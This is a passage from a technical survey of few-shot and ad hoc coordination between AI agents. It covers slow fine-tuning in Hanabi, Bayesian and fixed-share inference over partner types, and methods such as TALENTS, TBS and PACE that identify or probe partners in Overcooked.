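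The starting scores differ because the partners differed. In the table, the IQL agent averages 14.5 with the other four and the off-belief agent averages 5. In the most diverse set, each averages 8. The choice of partners may also have helped off-belief learning at the end, since every set includes an off-belief agent, and an off-belief learner should do well with that partner.

The evidence that adaptation is slow is stronger than the evidence for differences between methods, because the slowness appeared with every method and every set of partners. Each method had a single learner, so the gap between IQL and off-belief learning could partly reflect which agents were picked. All learners also adapted by IQL, so the off-belief agent had to switch methods while the IQL agent kept its original one.

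### Changing the training settings

The default settings came from earlier work that trained Hanabi agents from scratch to reach a high final score, with no limit on the number of games. Nekoei and colleagues varied these settings in two pairings, an IQL learner with an off-belief partner and an off-belief learner with an IQL partner. They measured average regret and the share of games that ended with a perfect score of 25.

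| Setting | Default | Effect on adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel threads, each running 80 games | 80 | About 20 worked best; 5 or 10 were too few |
| Replay buffer, the store of past games used for training | 100,000 games | About 50,000 worked best for the IQL learner, and 20,000, the smallest size tested, for the off-belief learner |
| Learning rate, the size of each change to the weights | 0.0000625 | About 0.0001 worked best; much lower rates learned little and much higher ones overshot |
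| Batch size, the number of examples behind each update | Not stated | Smaller was better for the IQL learner; about 256 was best for the off-belief learner |

Running fewer games at once helps because the learner updates its weights more often for each turn it plays. If it runs too few, the games in its replay buffer become too similar. A smaller buffer discards old games sooner, but it also reduces variety.

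These defaults make adaptation within a few games almost impossible. With 80 threads of 80 games each, the learner plays 6,400 games at once. When each has finished once, the learner has played 640 times as many games as a ten-game limit allows. Even with the number of threads that worked best, it plays 1,600 games at once. Tuning made a considerable difference, but Nekoei and colleagues concluded that even their best fine-tuned agent fell well short of few-shot learning.

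### Why continued training is slow

Nekoei and colleagues were not surprised that adaptation was slow, because the agents' original training had not taught them to adapt quickly. Self-play trains weights θ to maximise J(π_θ, π_θ), the score an agent gets when playing with a copy of itself. Two sets of weights with equal scores count as equally good, even if one could adapt to a new partner after five games and the other only after five million.

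Training for few-shot coordination would have to include the adaptation itself. Let θ₁ be the weights at the first meeting with partner j, and θₜ the weights after the updates from the first t − 1 games. The aim would then be to choose θ₁ to maximise

E[Σ J(π_θₜ, πⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the T games of the budget and the average is over partners. Since the ceilings don't depend on the weights, this is the same as minimising average adaptation regret. Research on single agents calls this approach meta-learning, and Nekoei and colleagues hoped that their benchmark would lead to similar methods for teams.

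Each update is also small. The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. At the default rate, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 160 updates in the same direction. A convention affects play in many positions, and the learner has to see enough of them to correct its estimates. Raising the learning rate allows larger changes, but in the experiments this soon led to overshooting.

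Scores are too noisy to show reliably, over a few games, which changes help. In the released human games, two-player scores have a standard deviation of 1.86 points. If an agent plays ten games with each of two strategies, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the results could easily fail to show which strategy is a point better. Scores between badly matched agents probably vary more, because some games end at zero when the team loses its last life.

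The partner's moves contain far more information. In a 65-turn game the partner acts about 32 times, so ten games provide more than 300 actions, many of which reveal how it gives or reads hints. Q-learning uses these actions only as events that lead to higher or lower rewards, with no separate step for inferring which convention would explain them. Because the moves contain so much information, the original challenge's budget of ten games was more reasonable than it may seem. Bard and colleagues wanted agents to recognise the intent behind the moves they watched, which a learner that improves only by trial and error can't do.

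### What the experiment left out

Nekoei and colleagues tested only two-player games. Regret works the same way with more players, but diversity becomes harder to measure because the partners form groups. For three players, Nekoei and colleagues suggest checking 2 × (|P| choose 3) combinations from a pool P, which is 20 for five agents and 240 for ten.

The partners also stayed fixed, which keeps the problem well defined, but a human partner would adapt too over thousands of games. Two players who both adapt might settle on a shared convention sooner, or each might keep adjusting to habits the other has just dropped. The pool contained no agents that imitate people or follow hand-written rules, and Nekoei and colleagues listed both as future work.

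The results also come from a single game, and Hanabi depends unusually heavily on hidden meanings. There is some evidence that fine-tuning is slow in other games. In Overcooked, *CooT* found no clear upward trend in performance over 50 episodes for a baseline that fine-tuned its weights with each new partner.

### Hanabi since 2023

Later work has almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores for separately trained copies of the same agent. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used independent PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Training included a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the agent's choices. Increasing the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while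 the self-play score barely changed.

A small game from the same paper shows why this helps. Two players each choose one of three actions. They score 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. With a small entropy bonus, separate training runs settle on the first or the second action, and agents paired across runs average 0. With a large enough bonus, an agent can't rely on its partner to make one particular choice, so the third action scores best on average and every run settles on it. After training, the agents drop the randomness and always take their preferred action. But in Yokai, another cooperative game with hidden cards, a bonus large enough to make separate runs agree also stopped the agents from learning to play well.

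Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, changed how the agent represents the game. Their agent, R3D2, reads a text description of the position and compares it with text descriptions of the possible moves. Swapping two colours changes only a few words of the text, whereas the usual encoding as a string of bits hides the similarity. A single network can also handle two to five players, because an extra player only adds lines to the description. R3D2 trained by ordinary self-play, yet it scored about as well with separately trained copies as with itself. It also generally outscored the baselines when paired with agents trained by other methods. When the partners were off-belief agents, for example, it outscored the plain Q-learning and Other-Play agents. All of these tests were zero-shot, and Sudhakar and colleagues name few-shot coordination as a direction for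 future work.

Dizdarević and colleagues supplied the human-like partners that the 2023 pool lacked. They trained networks to predict players' moves in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live. These imitators copied people well but coped badly with unfamiliar positions. In self-play, one two-player version scored zero in 11% of games and the other in 18%. The researchers then trained them further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. This nearly eliminated the zeros and raised the average scores to 22.55 and 22.97. The finished bots still predicted 63% of human moves in games they had not seen, slightly fewer than the pure imitators did.

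Researchers who enter the challenge get 1,858 recorded two-player games to learn from, and then a single run of 1,000 games with the bots. Dizdarević and colleagues relate this to few-shot coordination but point out that the adaptation happens offline, from recordings made before the agent meets its partner. Some of the first results were:

| Agent | Human games used | Average score with the bots |
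|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Imitator alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Best response to an imitator | Full dataset | 22.59 |

The best-response agents first build a model of human play from the recordings and can then practise with it indefinitely. This avoids one of the main problems with fine-tuning, where every update uses up real games with the partner. With the full dataset, the agents score almost as high as the bots' own average of 22.76. With 1,858 games, they score lower than off-belief learning, which used no human games at all, so small samples of human play were less useful here than a good general strategy.

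Most recently, Chirra and colleagues tested several of these methods with the human-like bots and with Will-Hanabi, the convention-following bot from the previous section. They also trained a hybrid agent. A language model (GPT-6 Astra in the version below) reads a description of human conventions and writes a program that follows them. A neural network then trains by self-play with an added penalty, −λ log π(a_code | τ), which is large when the network gives a low probability to the move the program chose. With λ at 0.2, the program guides the choice of convention while self-play improves the rest.

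| Agent | Separately trained copies | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO, ordinary entropy | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

(The off-belief score with the human-like bots is lower than the one in the challenge. Chirra and colleagues averaged over four trained agents.)

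High entropy adds almost nine points between copies but brings no clear gain with either outside partner. Off-belief agents showed the same pattern in 2023, scoring 24 together and between 0 and 9 with agents trained by the other methods. The hybrid does well in all three columns, and its score with the Will-Hanabi bot is higher than the bot's self-play score of 21.05.

However, the hybrid succeeds without learning from its partner. Its weights stay fixed during the test, and both outside partners follow versions of the H-group conventions, the published system that the language model had been exposed to in text.

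## Choosing among known partner types

Fine-tuning was slow in Hanabi partly because the learner learned from its partner's moves only through their effect on the score. A learner can get much more from the same moves if it already has a list of ways the partner might play and a prepared response to each, because it then only has to work out which entry fits. Researchers call these entries types, and *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) finds that most type-based methods use Bayes' rule to identify a teammate's type.

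### Updating a belief over types

Each type θ gives a probability π(a | H, θ) for every action a that the partner could take after history H. The learner begins with a prior belief P(θ), often the same for every type. After the partner has taken actions a₁ to aₜ, the belief becomes

P(θ | Hₜ) = P(θ) L(θ) / Σ P(θ′) L(θ′),

where the sum runs over all types on the list. L(θ) = π(a₁ | H₀, θ) × … × π(aₜ | Hₜ₋₁, θ) is the probability that a partner of type θ would have taken exactly those actions.

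Suppose one type of Hanabi partner signals a playable card by its rank 90% of the time, and another does so 20% of the time. If the learner starts with equal belief in both, each rank hint multiplies the odds of the first type by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Three such hints bring the odds to 91 to 1, a probability of 0.99. A partner can give three hints in one game.

The learner still has to choose an action based on its belief about the partner's type. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse a learner that calculates each action's expected return under every type, then averages the returns, weighted by belief. It also plans ahead through the resulting belief updates, so an action's value includes the benefit of learning about the partner's type. Learners that probe their partners build on this idea. The computation needed for this planning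 grows exponentially with the size of the game. The three systems described below avoid it by playing the response prepared for whichever type is currently most likely.

Albrecht and colleagues show that the learner's predictions eventually become accurate if the partner keeps one type, that type is on the list, and the learner gives every listed type a nonzero starting probability. They don't establish how long this takes. The learner may also never find out which type it is facing. In one example, two types punish a bad move by refusing to cooperate ever again, one with probability 0.1 and the other with 0.5. Once the partner has started to refuse, both types act the same way from then on, so the learner can't tell them apart but no longer needs to in order to predict the partner's actions.

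A learner's prior over partner types can affect its payoffs for a surprisingly long time. In repeated games, Albrecht and colleagues tested a learner that initially gave more weight to types that would let it earn a high payoff. It consistently earned more than a learner that started with equal weights, apparently because its first actions steered the partner towards a profitable pattern of play.

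Experts can write the types by hand, or a program can extract them from records of earlier play. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) describes PLASTIC-Policy, which takes the second approach. For each team it has played with, the agent stores a policy it learned with that team and a model that predicts the team's behaviour from similar past situations. With a new team, it keeps a probability that the team matches each earlier one, and it has to use one of its stored policies.

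### Seven Hanabi agents

Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts apply the idea to two-player Hanabi in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*. Their list has seven policies: two agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO from different random seeds (MAPPO-1 and MAPPO-2), a Rainbow agent, and four rule-based bots (Holmesbot, Valuebot, Iggi and Piers).

Hanabi adds a difficulty, because the partner's hints depend on the learner's own hand, which the learner can't see. A hint that would be normal for Iggi if the hand contains a playable 1 might be strange otherwise. The learner therefore has to infer the policy and the hand together. It does this by Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that replaces one hard joint guess with two easier guesses in turn. Let u be the partner's latest action and s the state of the game. Given its current guess π about the policy, the learner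 draws a possible hand h with probability

P(h | π, u, s) ∝ P(u | h, π, s) P(h | π, s),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Given that hand, it then draws a new policy with probability

P(π | h, u, s) ∝ P(u | π, h, s) P(π | h, s).

A single draw is unreliable, so the learner acts on the policy it has drawn most often so far. It also deletes any policy that gives the partner's action a probability close to zero. Its prepared response to each policy is a copy of that policy, on the assumption that agents play best with themselves. That assumption doesn't always hold even here, since Holmesbot scores 15.76 with itself and 17.49 with Valuebot.

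A single game was usually enough when the partner's policy was on the list. The learner averaged 19.98 points with Rainbow as its partner. Rainbow scores 22.01 with itself and averages 8.87 with the seven fixed policies.

Zand and colleagues then made the test harder by removing the partner's own policy from the list, and let the pair play several games. The learner starts adapting from scratch in each game until one ends with a score above zero. It then keeps the policy it was using at the end of that game. In the table, k is the number of games the pair has already played. The second column is the average for the six remaining policies without any adaptation.

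| Partner | Fixed policies | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 | Best policy on the list | Partner with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-1 | 6.47 | 10.44 | 12.84 | 14.52 | 16.41 | 23.99 |
| MAPPO-2 | 7.94 | 11.90 | 13.76 | 14.86 | 15.66 | 23.41 |
| Holmesbot | 3.36 | 13.31 | 16.45 | 17.33 | 17.49 | 15.76 |
| Iggi | 5.90 | 10.03 | 10.76 | 11.05 | 13.24 | 16.97 |
| Piers | 6.59 | 9.92 | 10.86 | 11.43 | 12.75 | 17.17 |
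| Rainbow | 6.69 | 11.36 | 13.45 | 14.21 | 16.30 | 22.01 |
| Valuebot | 3.93 | 14.28 | 16.72 | 17.24 | 17.44 | 18.50 |

Across the seven partners, the average score rises from 11.6 to 13.5 after one game and to 14.4 after four. This is few-shot coordination in the strict sense, and about 70% of the gain comes from the first game. The learner probably improves because it no longer has to start with a poor guess. In many of the games that scored zero, it was using the most compatible policy by the end, which suggests it identified the partner too late to avoid running out of lives.

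The learner keeps the first policy that scores above zero, so a lucky three points can commit it to a bad match. This may be why it gained only one point with Iggi when two more were available. A learner that carried its belief from game to game could keep correcting it.

After four games, however, the team loses more points because of the limits of the list than because of the learner's choices from it. The best policy on the list averages 15.6, only 1.2 points more than the learner, whereas the partners average 19.7 with copies of themselves. With MAPPO-1, the gap between the best listed policy and a copy of the partner is more than seven points, and inference cannot close it.

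Zand and colleagues also trained a single best response to all seven agents. It scored 6.03 with MAPPO-2 and 4.28 with Rainbow. The adaptive learner scored about twice as much or more in one game, even without those policies on its list. But the single best response is a weak baseline because it did badly even with partners it had trained with, and better training might have narrowed the gap.

*RecBayes* (2025) extends type inference to tasks in which the learner sees neither the full state nor, unlike in Hanabi, its teammates' actions. It trains a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, to recognise known teams from the learner's partial observations. The network worked in environments with up to nearly a million states, but it too chooses from a fixed set of teams.

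### When the partner switches type

Multiplying probabilities fails if the partner changes its strategy. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner that switches at random between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B. Once both actions have appeared, both types have a probability of zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. Adding the probabilities fixes this case but causes errors in others. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the only other type on the list plays A half the time. The beliefs settle at 2/3 for the correct type and 1/3 for the other, however long the partner keeps playing A.

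Fixed share, an update from the theory of online prediction, keeps the multiplication but then returns a little weight to every option. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analyse it together with related methods. With K types, let w_c be the weight of type c and ℓ_c its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the partner's latest action. The update has two steps:

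v_c = w_c e^(−ηℓ_c) / Σ w_j e^(−ηℓ_j)

new w_c = (1 − α) v_c + α/K

The learning rate η controls how strongly each action counts, and α is the sharing rate. If η = 1 and the loss is the negative log of the probability that the type assigned to the action, the first step is exactly Bayes' rule. Setting α = 0 removes the second step and leaves ordinary exponential weights.

With three types and α = 0.1, no weight can fall below 0.1/3 = 0.033. Suppose η = 1, and the partner's true type assigns a probability of 0.8 to each action the partner takes, while the other two types assign it 0.1. After 20 actions from the first type, the weights have settled at 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04. The partner then switches to the second type.

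| Actions since the switch | First type | Second type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The second type takes the lead two actions after the switch. With ordinary weights, each of the first 20 actions would have multiplied the odds against the second type by 8, leaving it a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸. Cancelling that evidence would take another 20 actions, so the second type would take the lead only at the 21st action after the switch. If the partner had played the first type for 1,000 actions, it would take 1,001.

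A learner that forgets old evidence recovers quickly, but it also reacts more to chance. In this example, one atypical action cuts the leading weight from 0.92 to 0.69, and two in a row change the learner's response.

### TALENTS

Li and colleagues' method of sorting Overcooked partners into clusters, mentioned earlier, uses fixed share. Their later paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), describes the full design, called TALENTS. It derives its partner types from 500 to 700 recorded games between trained agents, so nobody has to write them by hand.

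The first component is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data. The encoder reads 50 timesteps of an agent's play, τ, and produces a probability distribution q(z | τ) over a code z of eight numbers. The decoder takes a code drawn from this distribution, together with the current observation o, and predicts the agent's next 50 actions. Training maximises

E[log p(next actions | z, o)] − β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z)).

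The first term rewards accurate predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a simple standard one, p(z). Penalising it with weight β keeps the codes close together, so the decoder also produces sensible behaviour from codes between the recorded ones.

K-means, a common clustering algorithm, then groups the codes, and each cluster becomes a type. To choose the number of clusters, the method compares each code's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. In the Open layout, this gave 11 clusters. Agents trained with 11 clusters scored 866 there, about a third more than agents trained with one cluster (651) or 16 (649).

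One network, the cooperator, learns to respond to all the clusters. For each training episode, the algorithm picks a cluster c, draws a code from it and lets the decoder play the partner. The cooperator chooses its actions with probabilities

π(a | o, c) = softmax(f(o) + b_c),

where f(o) is the network's score for each action and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vector b_c has one number per action and is different for each cluster. The responses therefore share most of what they have learned, and each type only shifts the cooperator towards some actions and away from others.

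During a game, the decoder gives a probability to the partner's actual action under each cluster. TALENTS uses the negative log of this probability as the loss, updates the cluster weights by fixed share and acts on the cluster with the highest weight. The experiments used a sharing rate of 0.4, a learning rate of 0.2 and a cap of 1 on the loss. With these settings, evidence from five actions ago has lost more than nine tenths of its influence. If there are 11 clusters, every weight starts at 0.09, and a cluster's weight can't rise above about 0.13 even if it predicts perfectly while all the others fail. In practice the agent responds to what its partner has just done, and it would gain little from carrying its weights into another episode.

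The TALENTS paper tests its agent in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, time limits on orders and episodes of 2,400 timesteps. Each of the 12 held-out partners had learned with different bonuses and penalties for events such as washing plates or delivering dishes. TALENTS and a single best-response agent were both trained on the same two pools of partners, one of similar "preference" agents and one of ordinary self-play agents at several stages of training.

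| Layout | TALENTS, preference pool | Best response, preference pool | TALENTS, self-play pool | Best response, self-play pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 470 | 710 | 427 |
| Hallway | 643 | 454 | 636 | 366 |
| Ring | 648 | 640 | 596 | 289 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 79 | 34 | 56 |

A third pool gave a similar pattern. On the first three layouts, TALENTS also beat GAMMA, which generates training partners the same way but doesn't sort them into clusters. The self-play columns are the stricter test, because the held-out partners there were of a different kind from the training partners. TALENTS kept its lead in those columns, although its scores in Open and Hallway had standard errors of about 90 and 110 points.

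On Forced Coordination, the plain best response scored higher with all three pools, although each gap is within two standard errors. The layout already divides the work between the cooks, which leaves less for the agent to infer. The paper's explanation is that TALENTS trained with many weak partners and rarely earned a reward with them, and that its sampling rule made this worse by choosing such partners more often. If that is right, the agent failed to learn the task well, and better inference about the partner wouldn't have helped.

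To test fixed share, the researchers replaced the partner at step 1,200, halfway through the episode, with one that had different preferences. They compared TALENTS with an otherwise identical version that used ordinary exponential weights. The version without sharing failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half.

The researchers also recruited 119 people online. Each played one four-minute game each with TALENTS, GAMMA and the best response, in random order and on the same layout. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than those with either of the others (p = 0.003 for the overall effect of the agent). Participants also rated TALENTS above the best response for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. TALENTS had seen no human play in training, yet its clusters covered enough of what people do to be useful. The researchers had to slow the agents to human speed,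 which may have affected the agents' planning.

All of these results measure adaptation within a single episode. This put PACE at a disadvantage because it gathers evidence about a partner over several episodes. PACE averaged 313 points, while TALENTS averaged 606.

### Grouping partners by who works with whom

TALENTS puts two partners in the same cluster if they act alike. But partners who act differently may need the same response, and a small difference in behaviour can call for a new one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, groups partners by their scores together instead. Training produces pairs of agents, and the similarity of pairs A and B is

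s(A, B) = (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)) / (J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)),

the cross-play score of the mixed pairs divided by the self-play score of the original ones. A value near 1 means that the pairs can exchange members at almost no cost. A clustering algorithm finds groups with high similarity and chooses how many there should be. The method, called TBS, then trains a separate specialist for each group.

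TBS picks a specialist by predicting what the partner intends to do next, such as fetching an onion from a particular pile. It makes this prediction with one general network, trained on partners from every group, and with a separate network for each group, trained only on that group's partners. TBS starts the episode with a random specialist. At each step, it adds up how far each group network's predictions have been from the general network's, and plays the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

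Ni and colleagues first illustrate the idea in a signalling game of 16 rounds. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks one of four signals. Bob either passes or guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. He then sees the answer, so he can learn Alice's code as they play. With a small pool of training partners, a single best response did as well as TBS. As the pool grew, the best response fell behind, because it settled on a policy that adapted too little to each new Alice.

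In Overcooked, the researchers used ten training pairs and ten held-out partners. TBS matched or beat the single best response on six of seven layouts when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and on all seven when they couldn't. On Counter Circuit, the researchers varied the pool from 5 to 75 agents. Both methods improved with more partners, and TBS improved more. Type-based methods struggle when no known type resembles the new partner, and a larger pool makes it more likely that one will.

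Identifying the right response is only part of the problem. One baseline, which updates a Bayesian belief within the episode, chose the same action as the partner's original teammate more often than TBS did, but TBS had the higher average score.

Ni and colleagues also limited TBS's memory to the most recent steps and found that performance generally rose with the length of this window, up to the full 400 steps of the episode. TBS's partners kept the same strategy throughout, so old evidence stayed useful. The fast forgetting in TALENTS suits partners that switch strategies, so a designer who doesn't know which kind of partner to expect has to compromise on memory length.

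### A partner unlike every type

Beliefs over types are relative to the types considered, so a learner can become nearly certain of a type that predicts its partner badly. Suppose the learner starts with equal belief in two types, neither of which describes the partner well. If the first type gives each action the partner takes a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.05, then after ten actions the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1 in favor of the first type, and the learner is 99.9% sure of it.

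A wrong type is sometimes harmless. Albrecht and colleagues describe a learner that must match the actions of a partner who plays left, right, left, right. Both types on its list mispredict the partner about half the time, but both are correct on the second move, so the learner succeeds there. If the only type on the list plays right, left, right, left, the learner expects to match its partner on each next move but always chooses the opposite action.

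The TALENTS paper claims some protection against this. It states that, because of fixed share's regret bound, the agent's performance with a truly novel partner will be no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training. The bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove is much narrower. It applies to losses between 0 and 1 and to a forecaster that mixes its options according to their weights. Over T steps, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the best sequence of options with m − 1 switches by at most

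√((Tm/2)(ln K + ln(eT/m))),

if α and η have the best values for T and m. With 11 types, 2,400 steps and one switch, this comes to about 159, or 0.07 per step.

In TALENTS, the loss measures how badly a type predicts the partner's actions, so the bound limits prediction errors but not lost points. If every type predicts badly, the forecaster can match the best of them and still be useless. A type can also predict most actions correctly while its response fails. For example, a partner might move around the kitchen like the agents in one cluster but never wash a plate, so a cooperator that waits for clean plates would deliver nothing.

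Even the guarantee about predictions doesn't apply to the agent in the experiments. TALENTS follows the leading cluster instead of mixing them, and its sharing rate α is far from the best value, which is about 0.0004 for one switch in 2,400 steps. The general form of the bound adds ln(1/(1 − α))/η for every step without a switch. At the paper's settings this term is 2.55, but the loss on a step is never more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, and the evidence for TALENTS is its performance with the partners in the experiments.

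Ordinary regret also assumes that the partner would have acted the same way whatever the learner did. Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that in some settings where the other player reacts to the learner, any way of playing that does well on ordinary regret must do badly on a measure that counts those reactions. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) gives a cooperative example in which the learner doesn't know which of two strategies the partner will reward. The best it can do is choose at random, for an average payoff of 1.5 instead of 2. Such partners are plausible, according to the paper, because an agent might reasonably retreat to a safe, inferior strategy if its partner's first moves are not what it expected. The same problem arises with partners that are also learning.

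Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test that a learner can run during play to check whether its leading type is plausible. The learner scores how well the partner's actions agree with the probabilities the type assigns to them, then scores many action sequences simulated from the type itself. If the partner's score would be very unusual for a real member of the type, the learner rejects the type. It can then try other types or fall back on a cautious default. Neither Zand and colleagues' learner nor TALENTS runs such a test, so both always act as if some type on the list were right. Albrecht and colleagues also suggest adding to the list a model that learns from the partner's actions. The fixed types can guide the first episodes, and the model takes over if it starts to predict better.

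*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) replaces the list of known partner types with an estimate of what the partner can do. It describes each partner in its version of Overcooked by ten capabilities. For example, one test partner can't handle vegetables, and another can't cut food or deliver dishes. This kind of description can cover combinations of capabilities that no training partner had. But many joint plans in Overcooked earn similar rewards, so success also depends on the cooks' conventions, which a description of their capabilities leaves out.

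## Learning to probe a partner

Most of the learners in the last section identify a partner by watching it. They choose actions to score well with the most likely type of partner, and whatever they learn is a by-product. This works if the partner's ordinary play reveals its type. Otherwise, the learner has to choose actions that help it find out.

### When watching is not enough

*Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) gives the example of a robot car whose goal is to move into the next lane, in front of another car. A conservative driver would slow down to let it in, and an aggressive one would speed up. But if the robot car waits, both kinds of driver keep the same speed. The observed behaviour is then equally likely for both types, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however long the robot watches. The robot has to start moving over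 to see any difference.

Partial observation causes a similar problem. A poker player who always folds early never sees the opponent's cards, and a cook who stays on one side of a wall never sees what the other cook does behind it. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) develops two methods for estimating an opponent's strategy from partial observations. The methods' guarantees hold only if the player explores enough, and the paper leaves how to balance gathering information against winning to future work.

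Unlike in the three-block game, finding out about a partner usually costs points.

### When a probe pays for itself

Suppose a safe policy earns 0.5 per episode with any partner. The learner can instead spend one whole episode on a probe, which earns nothing but reveals how the partner plays. After that it can earn 0.8 per episode. Over N episodes, the safe policy earns 0.5N in total and probing first earns 0.8(N − 1). Probing is better when

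0.8(N − 1) > 0.5N,

which means N > 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67. The probe therefore pays from three episodes on.

| Budget (episodes) | Safe policy throughout | Probe first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

So the learner should never probe if its budget is one or two episodes, but with three or more it should probe immediately, since it loses 0.3 for each episode it delays.

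The number of episodes needed to make probing worthwhile depends on how reliable the probe is and how much reward the learner gives up to run it. If the probe works only half the time, and the learner returns to the safe policy when it fails, the learner averages 0.65 in later episodes and needs at least five episodes. If instead the probe takes only part of an episode, so the learner still earns 0.3 in that episode, two are enough.

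An agent that plans for its total return needs no extra incentive to make this calculation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that once the agent's belief counts as part of the state, the value of information appears in the plan "with no exploration bonus added by hand". The planning learner that Albrecht and colleagues analysed works this way. Such planning is infeasible in larger tasks, so researchers usually train a neural network instead, and the network may never learn that probing is worthwhile.

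### How PACE trains an agent to probe

*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tackles this problem with PACE, the method that did poorly compared with TALENTS when both had only one episode. The paper calls the other players peers because the method covers opponents as well as partners.

PACE trains the learner to maximise its return over several episodes with the same partner:

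E[Σₙ Σₜ rₙ,ₜ],

where rₙ,ₜ is the reward at step t of episode n, and the sums cover every step of every episode in the budget. Training joins the episodes into one long sequence, so a loss in the first can pay off in the fourth. This depends on the discount factor γ, which applies at every step. If an episode lasts 30 steps, γ = 0.9 shrinks a reward one episode away to 4% of its value, while γ = 0.99 leaves 74%. When Ma and colleagues tried 0.9, the learner didn't explore. A value of 0.999 kept the exploration but made training unstable, and they settled on 0.99.

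The learner also needs a memory of earlier episodes. A context encoder compresses its own past observations o and actions a into a vector z:

z = g( (1/N) Σₙ (1/Tₙ) Σₜ f(oₙ,ₜ, aₙ,ₜ) ).

Here f and g are small neural networks, N is the number of episodes so far, including the current one, and Tₙ is the number of steps in episode n. Averaging gives a vector of the same length regardless of how much history there is, but it discards the order of events. Before the first step, z is zero. The policy π(a | o, z) chooses an action based on the current observation o and the summary z. During the test, the weights stay fixed and only z changes.

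In principle, the return over several episodes already rewards useful probing, but Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning still tends to miss it. Probing helps only if the learner can also recognise what it observes and play accordingly. Until it can do both, probing earns no reward, so the learner soon learns not to probe.

PACE therefore adds a reward for making the partner identifiable. It starts from the mutual information between the partner ψ and the context C, which measures how much the context reveals about who the partner is:

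I(ψ; C) = H(ψ) − H(ψ | C) = H(ψ) + E[log P(ψ | C)].

H(ψ) is the uncertainty about the partner before play begins, and H(ψ | C) is the uncertainty that remains after the learner sees the context. With 18 equally likely partners, H(ψ) is log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. A context provides all 4.2 bits if only one partner could have produced it, and none if all 18 were equally likely to produce it. The training pool fixes H(ψ), so the learner can increase the mutual information only by acting in ways that make the true partner easier to recognise from the context.

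A second network, the identifier h, estimates P(ψ | C) by mapping z to a probability for each partner in the training pool. It is trained as an ordinary classifier, since the partner's identity is known during training. The identifier shares the context encoder with the policy, so training it also trains the encoder to keep the details that distinguish partners.

The exploration reward rᵉ at each step is the probability that the identifier gives to the actual partner. The learner's full reward is

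r + c·rᵉ,

where r is the reward from the task and c is a weight. (Ma and colleagues use the probability instead of its logarithm because it stays between 0 and 1.) In their Overcooked experiment, c starts at 0.2 and a correct delivery earns 10 points. With 18 partners and no evidence, rᵉ is about 0.06, and it approaches 1 as the identifier becomes certain. Identifying the partner 30 steps sooner is then worth about 30 × 0.2 × 0.94 = 5.6 points, more than half a delivery. The learner therefore gains from looking before it knows what to do with the information.

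The weight c falls steadily to zero over the first 25 million of 30 million training steps. For the last 5 million steps, the learner trains on the task reward alone, so training favors continued probing only if it raises the learner's return over the five episodes.

The exploration reward is absent at test time because computing it requires the partner's true identity, and a held-out partner isn't on the identifier's list anyway. By then, the policy has learned to probe its partner without the reward.

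### A kitchen with a hidden half

The cooperative test uses a partially observable version of Overcooked with six ingredients and nine recipes. A counter separates the two cooks, who pass ingredients and plates across it. The learner prepares dishes on the left, and its partner delivers them on the right. A wall also divides the kitchen into an upper and a lower room, and each cook sees only the room it is in.

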